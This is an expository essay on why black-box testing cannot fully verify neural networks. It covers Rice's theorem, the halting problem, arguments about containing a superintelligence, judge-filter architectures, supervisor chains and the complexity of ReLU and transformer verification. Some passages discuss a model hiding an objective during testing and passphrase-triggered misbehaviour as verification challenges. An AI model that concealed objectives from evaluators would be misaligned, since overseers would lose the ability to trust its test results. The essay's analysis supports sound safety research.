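# The Limits of Verifying a Neural Network Through Black-Box Access

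## Black-box access, white-box access and what it means to verify a model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell what a large network will do by skimming those numbers, so people usually test it by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. A tester who can do only this has black-box access, while one who can also read, run and alter everything inside the network has white-box access. Verifying a network means establishing that a property holds in every case the claim covers, which is more than estimating how often the property fails.

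Outside evaluators of AI systems usually have only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reported that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary external audits of leading systems had mostly analysed inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Such testing might fail to verify that a system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend, for either of two reasons, which writers on the subject often merge. The first is that no general method can answer some questions about programs, even with the complete code. Rice's theorem (1953) is the best-known result of this kind. The second is that some questions have answers that are in the weights but that an outside observer cannot learn from inputs and outputs.

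### A network as a function with weights

Mathematically, a neural network is a function f(w, x), where x is the input, such as an image or a passage of text in numerical form, and w is the list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network is made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple fixed rule such as ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. After training, the weights are fixed, so f depends only on x.

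A large language model has the same form. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe one in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* as a function "with bells and whistles", typically with billions of weights. It outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the function runs again.

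Different weights can give the same function. In the simplest case, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with their weights changes the list w but leaves the output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses this case as its opening illustration. Computer scientists call a property of a program semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. Black-box access can reveal semantic properties at most. For example, "the output is never negative" is semantic, but "the third neuron is active on this image" is not, because a swap can make it false without changing any output.

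### Levels of access

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access and gives a partial view of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, which covers documents and data about how the developer built the system.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search by trial and error |
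| Grey-box | Also see output probabilities or some activations, or train the model further through an interface | Attacks that follow the probabilities, further training to bring out dormant behaviour |
| White-box | Read, run and alter all weights and activations | Attacks that follow gradients (how the output shifts when a number shifts slightly), study of internal mechanisms |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, source code, documentation and internal test results | Checks on the data and methods, better-aimed tests |

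Outside-the-box access is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access, since a tester who has only the documents cannot query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. For verification this is as good as full white-box access, because the restriction guards against theft without limiting the analysis.

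Papers disagree on the borders between the access levels in the table. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning, or further training, as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. They class access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, as black-box, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs and system prompts of a deployed product but cannot see the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "grey-box audit" unless the auditors list what they could access.

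### Three kinds of claim

A developer might claim that a model never does X, that it does X in fewer than one case in a million, or that it does not have goal G. These claims need different evidence, even though they sound like stronger and weaker versions of one assurance.

The "never" claim is a semantic property that covers every possible input. One counterexample refutes it, but clean test results prove it only if the tests exhaust the inputs or something else is known about the function. Language models usually turn raw scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every token a probability above zero, so unrestricted sampling can eventually produce almost any text. For these models, "never" has to mean something like "with a probability below a stated bound, on every input".

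The rate claim is also semantic, but only once someone specifies which million cases it covers. A failure rate measured on ordinary customers' requests gives no information about requests from an attacker who is looking for failures. A model that misbehaves only when given one particular passphrase may satisfy the rate claim but violate the "never" claim. A service with 100 million requests a day can meet the one-in-a-million standard and still fail close to a hundred times daily.

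Whether the goal claim is semantic depends on what a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard compare two families of definition. On the behavioural definition, a system has a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is pursuing this goal" predicts its choices well. For example, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese has the goal of getting cheese. A goal in this sense depends only on inputs and outputs. On the mechanistic definition, a goal is a distinct state inside the model. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Two models with identical behaviour could then have different goals, and querying them could not reveal the difference.

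Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with both. If every path through the maze ends in the same place, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing that place with perfect skill. It is also unclear whether the mouse's goal is this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that conclusion is too strong, the claim "it does not have goal G" cannot be checked until somebody has specified both G and what counts as having it.

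Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort claims similarly in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a capability is present or to bound a model's bias, but not to show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This argument covers two distinct cases. If some untried input would reveal the objective, the two models differ as functions, and a better-chosen test could expose the difference. If no input would reveal it, the models differ only internally, and no behavioural test can tell them apart. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) blur this distinction in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They give "does this network ever reach a certain internal state?"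 as an example of a semantic property, although they define semantic properties as concerning a program's overall behaviour or output.

### Making "aligned" precise

Researchers must define alignment mathematically before they can prove theorems about it, and the definition they choose determines which kind of claim they study.

Melo and colleagues use a judge function, which takes an input and the model's output and returns true if the output is acceptable and false if not. A model is aligned when the judge returns true for every input, which is a "never" claim. They assume that the judge exists. Writing one that captures what people value is a separate problem, and probably the harder one in practice.

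A score over all inputs is a less strict standard. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) assigns each system a number between 0 and 1 and calls it aligned if the number is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerance someone has to choose. If the score is the share of inputs the system handles correctly, calling a system aligned is a rate claim that weights all inputs equally.

The remaining approach compares goals. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) represents a person's values as a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and calls a robot exactly aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under that function. If the robot is itself maximising a reward function, every course of action that is best under the robot's function must also be best under the person's. The two functions need not match, and nobody could confirm from behaviour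 alone that they did, because infinitely many reward functions make the same actions best. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

### Sound, complete and tractable

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and returns a verdict on whether it has a given property. It is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects a system that has it. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system, so that doubling the size multiplies the time by at most a constant factor. It is difficult to achieve all three at once, although a verifier can be sound and tractable by rejecting every system, or complete and tractable by certifying every system.

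Working tools can answer "unknown" as well as yes or no. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for such tools, which gives each tool a network file, a precisely stated property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time or giving up earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Because one error cancels fifteen successes, the scoring pushes designers to give up completeness to protect soundness.

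Even a sound proof is about a mathematical model of the network. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas the running network rounds its numbers, so whether an input very close to the boundary is a counterexample can depend on how the network's arithmetic is carried out.

Statistical tests explicitly relax soundness. Brown and colleagues, for instance, state one upper limit on the probability that a misaligned robot passes and another on the probability that an aligned robot fails.

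### A worked example: finding one threshold

Agarwal illustrates these ideas with a very simple classifier. Its input x is a number between 0 and 1, and its output is 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The classifier is acceptable if θ is at most 0.05, meaning that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the input range.

A tester with black-box access tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A classifier with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 on all nine, and so does an unacceptable classifier with θ = 0.06. The two differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06, none of which the tester tried. A sound verifier that has only these nine results must reject both.

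Now suppose the tester uses the fact that there is a single threshold and chooses each input based on the last result. She begins at 0.5 and sees a 1, so θ is below 0.5. She tries 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625, and sees a 1 each time. At 0.03125 she sees a 0. For both classifiers, θ now lies between 0.03125 and 0.0625. The sixth input, 0.046875, separates them. The classifier with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and is certainly acceptable, while the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. A seventh input, 0.0546875, confirms that the classifier with θ = 0.06 has failed. Each query halves the interval that could contain θ, so nine queries narrow it to about 0.002, compared with 0.1 for nine evenly spaced queries.

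She could have settled the matter with a single query at 0.05, unless the threshold was exactly 0.05. This limits what the example shows. Agarwal proves that for any n queries there is a pass mark for which a sound verifier must wrongly reject a band of acceptable classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or 0.05 for nine queries. But Agarwal chooses the pass mark after the tester has fixed the queries, and a real tester normally knows it beforehand. The broader impossibility result rests on a separate assumption about richer systems, that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one agree on all of them.

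A small change to the classifier shows why that assumption matters. Suppose θ is 0.04 and the classifier also outputs 0 for inputs between 0.7001 and 0.7002. Bisection still converges on 0.04 and never queries the flawed interval. A thousand evenly spaced queries miss it too. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) presents the same contrast as a result in learning theory. Binary search finds a single threshold with exponentially fewer queries than random examples would require. But if the function may instead be positive on one interval of unknown position and width, no finite number of negative results can confirm that the interval is absent. How much the flaw matters depends on the claim. The classifier still outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, but the claim that it outputs 1 on every input above 0.05 is false. A claimed failure rate below one in a million is also false, because the flaw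 takes up one ten-thousandth of the range.

The assumptions a tester can make about a system's structure therefore matter as much as the number of queries. Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can verify exact alignment if a robot acts rationally on a reward that is a weighted sum of features known to both sides, and if the tester can ask about that reward or about the robot's preferences between courses of action. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can ask only about single actions. Nothing guarantees that a language model meets these conditions. Attacks that steal a network's weights through queries also depend on structure. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), they exploit the fact that a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and search for the creases between them, where a neuron switches on or off. These attacks work on relatively small, simple networks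 that compute with high-precision numbers, but not on the larger, lower-precision networks studied in that paper.

With white-box access, the reader doesn't have to guess at the structure. As a network, the threshold classifier is one neuron that computes w·x − b and outputs 1 when the result is positive, so anyone who can read the weights can calculate θ = b/w without running a query. The version with the hidden flaw needs additional neurons, and their presence alone would be a warning that the single-threshold assumption is false. In a model with billions of weights, however, no weight is labeled "threshold", and the reader has to work out what the weights compute together.

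## Rice's theorem and the undecidability of alignment

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer a certain question about programs, and Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same holds for nearly every question about what programs do. Writers on AI have drawn broad conclusions from these results. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a paper on teaching, Rice's theorem means that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour can never be total. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Whether such conclusions hold for an actual neural network depends on the assumptions of Rice's theorem, which are easiest to see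 in its proof.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether the program will stop on that input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

These programs have no limit on time or memory. Their standard mathematical model is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape.

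*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose such an algorithm, D, exists and always correctly returns "halts" or "runs forever". We can then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. G loops forever if D returns "halts" and stops if D returns "runs forever". When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of D's output. D is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that D is always right.

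### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem extends this to semantic properties, which concern only a program's inputs and outputs. It states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof is a reduction showing that anyone with such an algorithm could use it to solve the halting problem. The steps below follow the version in Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

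1. Let P be the property, and suppose that a verifier V decides it for every program. Consider the silent program, which runs forever on every input and never outputs anything. Assume for now that it lacks P. Some other program, q, has P.
2. Take any program M and any input w. The aim is to find out whether M halts on w.
3. Write a new program, M′. Whatever input y it receives, M′ first runs M on w without showing any of that run. If the run ends, M′ goes on to do whatever q does with y.
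4. If M halts on w, M′ gives the same outputs as q, only later, so it has P. If M runs forever on w, M′ never gets past its first stage. It then behaves exactly like the silent program, so it lacks P.
5. Give the text of M′ to V. The verdict "has P" means that M halts on w, and "lacks P" means that it does not. V has solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so V cannot exist.
6. If the silent program has P after all, choose a q that lacks it and read V's verdicts the other way round.

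Step 6 covers claims that a system never does something objectionable, because a program that outputs nothing satisfies them. If q is a program that prints a forbidden text, M′ is safe exactly when M runs forever on w.

Rice's theorem is well established. Forster, Kirst and Smolka formalised a proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives another proof that avoids the split between steps 1 and 6 and so works in a stricter logic.

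### What the theorem gives the verifier

In step 5 the verifier receives the complete text of M′, which it may read, run and alter for as long as it likes. Pérez-Acle, whose imaginary gatekeeper has the same freedom, calls the remaining obstacle "computational, not informational". Rice's theorem therefore applies just as much with access to a network's weights as with black-box access, so an auditor cannot cite it as a reason to ask for the weights.

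Rice's theorem covers black-box testers only because they are no better off than people who can read the code. Anyone with the code can run every test an outsider can, so a general method for outsiders would also work for readers, and the theorem rules out such a method for readers. This argument doesn't show how much more a reader can learn than an outsider. For example, the tester who tried nine evenly spaced inputs on a threshold classifier lacked information that reading the weights would have supplied immediately.

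Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as Gumbau Mezquita's example "the description has at most 100 states", which can be checked by counting. It also doesn't cover a goal in the mechanistic sense, meaning a distinct state inside the model. But a property the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever reach a given line of its own code, because that line could come directly after an instruction to run M on w, and the program would then reach it only if M halts on w.

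### What a general verifier can still confirm

When a rule is undecidable, there may still be a method that confirms every violation or one that confirms every compliant program, but not both. Pérez-Acle compares three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to programs written by an AI assistant: never perform a forbidden operation, never let the published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the first rule by running the program until it happens, but no method can confirm every program that complies. For the other two rules, no method can confirm every violation either. For example, a program may publish the same report under both versions of the secret until its output pauses under one of them. The gatekeeper cannot tell whether the program has stopped or is just slow.

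Sound verifiers for prohibitions exist, but each must miss some safe programs. For any such verifier, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it misses and that is only slightly longer than the verifier itself. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound verifier can never accept such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Anyone who knows that the verifier is sound can therefore see that the program is safe, although the verifier cannot certify it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar program to argue that an AI verifier cannot be accurate, trusted and as good as a human reasoner all at once.

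Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on self-referring ones, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is weak evidence about AI, because small random programs differ from trained networks. It does show that an impossibility theorem reveals little about how often a verifier would fail in practice.

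### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the reduction to a controller that lets an AI act only when a harm checker predicts that the action is safe. The checker receives the AI's program and a description of the world. The paper assumes an exact definition of harm. Its example program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and, if T halts, carries out a harmful action. T itself can do no harm because it has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts, so a checker that judged every such case correctly would solve the halting problem.

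This alone shows only that some programs defeat any harm checker. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate every possible program, and that the state of the world can encode any input to one. The argument depends mainly on this assumption. If R will execute whatever program D describes, the question is undecidable even for one fixed R, since D can vary without limit. An engineer who understood R completely would still have no general method for predicting what it does in each new situation. Alfonseca and colleagues also reject the usual remedy, which is to restrict the programs and inputs, as engineers do when they verify train-scheduling software. In their view, a machine cannot work within such restrictions if it is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

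The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safety impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER answers the assumption about simulation by arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

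The HaltHarm construction supports this reply. It treats running T as harmless because T is isolated. A machine with no harmful actions available could run any program in isolation without ever hurting anyone. For the harm question to be undecidable, the machine's actions in the world must also depend on the results of arbitrary computations. This assumption is realistic for many useful AI agents, which act on the results of code they have run, but designers can limit that dependence.

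Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They write that a harm checker can, at best, have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. CSER concedes in turn that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

### How hard a particular program can be

The halting problem for a single program and a single input is always decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. Working out which of the two is correct can be easy or extremely hard.

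Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting for a given number of states. No algorithm can identify them for every number of states. At the time, about 40 five-state machines were believed never to halt, but nobody had proved it. Four years later, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, reported that an online collaboration had settled every five-state case. The proof, checked in full by Coq, covers 181,385,789 machines and shows that the longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Since no universal method exists, the collaborators wrote many partial ones, each able to handle a large family of machines. The remaining thirteen machines needed individual proofs.

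This strongly supports the reply about particular programs, but Blanchard and colleagues also describe machines that show the reply's limits. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude found a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann proposed it, so that machine never halts. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. So even when a program is short and fully legible, a given system of proof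 may be unable to settle whether it halts, and a proof that does exist may never be found.

### Building systems that come with a proof

The reply about particular programs is most convincing for software that people wrote to be understood, but a trained network may be hardly more transparent than an arbitrary program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of their 2025 article, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether a judge function would approve all of its outputs. They explain this with a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to detect it afterwards.

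One way is to assemble the system from parts already proven to have the desired property. If every permitted way of combining the parts preserves that property, everything built from them has it too. For example, if a network's output is meant to be a probability, a final step that replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1 guarantees a number in the right range, whatever the earlier layers compute. Some programming languages apply a similar principle. A commenter in the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the examples of Idris and Coq, whose rules ensure that every program they accept will halt. They also reject some programs that would have halted. As verifiers, they are therefore sound but incomplete.

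In the other construction, the judge examines each of the model's outputs before it leaves the system. If the judge disapproves, the system returns a default output that is known to pass. Melo and colleagues point out that the combined system is then aligned by the judge's standard for every input. The proof requires only that the model and the judge halt and that the default is acceptable, so the system can be verified even if the model is a black box that cannot be. The guarantee covers only the system's outputs, and the model inside may have any goal.

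The guarantee then depends on having an adequate judge. Melo and colleagues describe existing filters such as Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples to block harmful text, as practical counterparts that lack the guarantee. A judge that sees only one output at a time could also approve ten fragments of code that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Showing it the whole history would help, but someone would then have to specify which histories are acceptable.

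### From a single network to an agent

Rice's theorem does not make the alignment of a fixed-size neural network undecidable. Its proof relies on programs that might run forever, whereas an ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations and always halts. If the network's input has L bits, a verifier can in principle run it on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. Melo and colleagues therefore call alignment decidable for such networks, though a 300-bit input already has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same holds for a language model with a cap on the length of its input and output.

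Melo and colleagues go too far when they claim that guaranteeing that an autonomous system halts also makes its other properties decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M on an input w for n steps, and print a forbidden text if M has finished by then and "OK" otherwise. This program halts on every input. But it prints the forbidden text on some input exactly when M halts on w, so no algorithm can decide, for all programs of this kind, whether they ever print it. Pérez-Acle uses almost the same program to prove his result about always answering. This undecidability doesn't apply to fixed-size networks because they always halt and also have a finite number of possible inputs.

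An agent can lose both advantages. In a typical agent, software passes text to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model may also write notes to files and read them later. A Turing machine is a finite set of rules joined to an unlimited memory, so a finite network with unlimited external storage can in principle compute anything a Turing machine can. Each run of the network still halts, but the loop might not. It can then be undecidable whether such an agent will ever take a certain action, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every task a user might give it.

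Guarantees about a single run of the network also hold when it runs in a loop. If no input makes the network output a command to delete files, an agent that acts only through the network's commands will never issue one, no matter how long it runs. Properties that depend on accumulated history are harder to guarantee. An agent could write a script that deletes files one line at a time and run it a week later, and a rule against deletion commands would catch neither the writing nor the command to run the script.

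Limiting running time makes these properties decidable. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This also limits how much the agent can read, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Pérez-Acle works out how long checking takes in the worst case. With a limit of T steps, a checker can determine whether a program does something forbidden by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. But for any checker that is always right, there is a short program that takes the checker roughly T steps to judge. The program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached before the time limit is wrong. Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with m bits has about 2^m possible states and must eventually halt or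 repeat a state, so every question about it is decidable, but a checker may need on the order of 2^m steps to answer.

### Systems that modify themselves

A safety certificate for a system may no longer hold after the system rewrites itself, so whoever permits the change needs to know beforehand whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita addresses this problem by representing self-modification as a fixed rule that takes the current program and returns its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof treats this preservation as a semantic property and applies Rice's theorem.

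Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can predict whether the successor will be safe, even when the current program is known to be safe. His own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program has the required property if it halts on every input, and the update changes the program so that it can halt only on input 0. No successor has the property, so when the current program is known to have it, the correct prediction is always that the successor will not. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can decide in general whether the current program has the property.

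His conclusion is true of some other update rules. Suppose "safe" means answering 0 to the input 0, and the successor's answer to 0 is whatever the current program answers to 1. A program can answer 0 to the input 0 immediately, but answer 0 to the input 1 only after running M on w. This program is safe, and its successor is safe exactly when M halts on w. Knowing that a system is safe now therefore does not provide a general method for predicting whether it will remain safe.

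This result also concerns arbitrary programs, but designers can choose the update rule. They could, for example, allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, known as proof-carrying code, and notes that the system must forgo safe improvements whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

### Supervisors of supervisors

Developers might instead have a second AI check the first, a third check the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces an unconditional guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations, and one that is equally capable is just as hard to verify. Adding more supervisors does not by itself make the last one trustworthy, which is a real problem for plans in which AI systems oversee one another.

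But he defines a weak supervisor as one whose verdict depends only on the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, which describes a black-box tester. A supervisor with the code can also learn how the system behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "return 0" knows its output for infinitely many inputs. Here he conflates the limits of observing a system with the limits of analysing it.

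Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code long, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, and the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after its announcement. A proof checker can check proofs without being able to find them, and it does not rewrite itself. A chain of supervisors can therefore end in a fixed checker that people have inspected. People still have to trust that checker, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge of proof assistants generally, but not another general AI. For alignment, somebody would first have to state precisely what the proof should establish.

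### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and one given machine

Gumbau Mezquita also challenges the claim that finite, halting systems avoid undecidability. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the links between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") that are true in every finite structure.

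The proof uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, a logician can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M ending in a halt, with time steps and tape cells as the objects. If M halts, the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M runs forever, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A method for recognising which sentences hold in every finite structure would therefore identify the machines that never halt. Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as hardware configurations and concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

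The theorem has no consequences for a single given machine. A corollary to the theorem states that exhaustive search can decide safety for any specific finite structure. The same is true for any collection of machines with an upper limit on their size, because there are only finitely many structures up to that size. Safety is undecidable only when the size has no limit.

The theorem also rules out only a single procedure that handles every sentence that could state a safety requirement. A particular requirement may still have an ordinary proof that covers hardware of every size. For example, the proof that a judge blocks the outputs it rejects does not depend on the machine's size.

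Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-improving AI needs a guarantee for whatever configuration it adopts next. This is a good argument if the AI can keep moving to larger hardware without anyone checking it again. If people check it before each move, each check covers one finite machine, so it is decidable in principle and the remaining obstacle is the time it takes.

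## The cost of proving properties of a finite network

Trying every input would show whether a fixed-size network ever breaks a given rule, but it would take far too long. A verifier with white-box access can instead analyze a whole region of inputs at once. The time this saves depends on the network and the rule.

### A network with four patterns

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so its output is a linear function of its input. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a region with straight edges is easy, because the maximum always occurs at a corner.

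Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the second computes h₂ = ReLU(a − b). The output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The possible inputs form a square. Each of the two neurons switches between on and off along a different diagonal of the square. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern.

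| Neurons that are on | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ only | a + b − 1 | 1, at a = 1, b = 1 |
| h₂ only | a − b | 1, at a = 1, b = 0 |
| Both | 2a − 1 | 1, wherever a = 1 |

The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the property holds. Four short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

Each extra neuron can double the number of patterns, so a network with 300 neurons, tiny by current standards, has 2^300 conceivable patterns. Many of them never occur. For example, three straight lines cut a square into at most seven pieces, so a third neuron would bring the count to at most seven rather than eight. But the number that do occur can still grow exponentially as a network gets deeper.

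### Why a fast general method is unlikely

In their 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that can be checked quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the evidence is that input, since running the network on it once confirms the violation. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. A polynomial-time method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible (P ≠ NP).

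Translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Ladner and colleagues describe test networks built from such puzzles, and the following construction has the same shape and size.

1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
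2. For the clause "p or q or not r", add the neuron ReLU(r − p − q). It outputs 1 when r is true and p and q are false, which is the only way to make the clause false, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up these neurons. The total is 0 exactly when every clause is true.
4. An input of one half for every variable would also make this total 0, although it is neither true nor false. To exclude such inputs, add two neurons per variable that compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Sum these separately.

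The 3-SAT puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals 0. So anyone who could quickly decide whether such an input exists for every network with one hidden layer could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

The verifier in this argument has all the weights, so the obstacle is computation, as with Rice's theorem. A tester with black-box access faces the same obstacle and also has incomplete information about the network. Every violation can be shown with short evidence, but no one knows of a kind of short evidence that exists for every compliant network, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. A proof that a network is safe may be exponentially long, and would then be impractical to check even if someone else supplied it.

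These results describe the worst case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites them to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but notes that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. For example, four of the tools that Ladner and colleagues tested solved all 100 of the puzzle networks, some of which had as many as 100 variables.

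### Transformers and texts of any length

Language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that either accept or reject a text, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any text. Many verification tasks reduce to this question. For example, to prove that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value, a verifier would check whether it accepts any text that breaks the pattern.

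The difficulty depends on how attention works, how precisely the transformer stores numbers and how long a text may be.

| Source | Attention | Precision | Text length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | Averages the positions that tie for the highest score | Unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the text's length | Any | Undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Any computable kind | Any | Capped | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the cap is written |
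| Sälzer and colleagues | Several kinds, including the softmax attention used in practice | Fixed | Any | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
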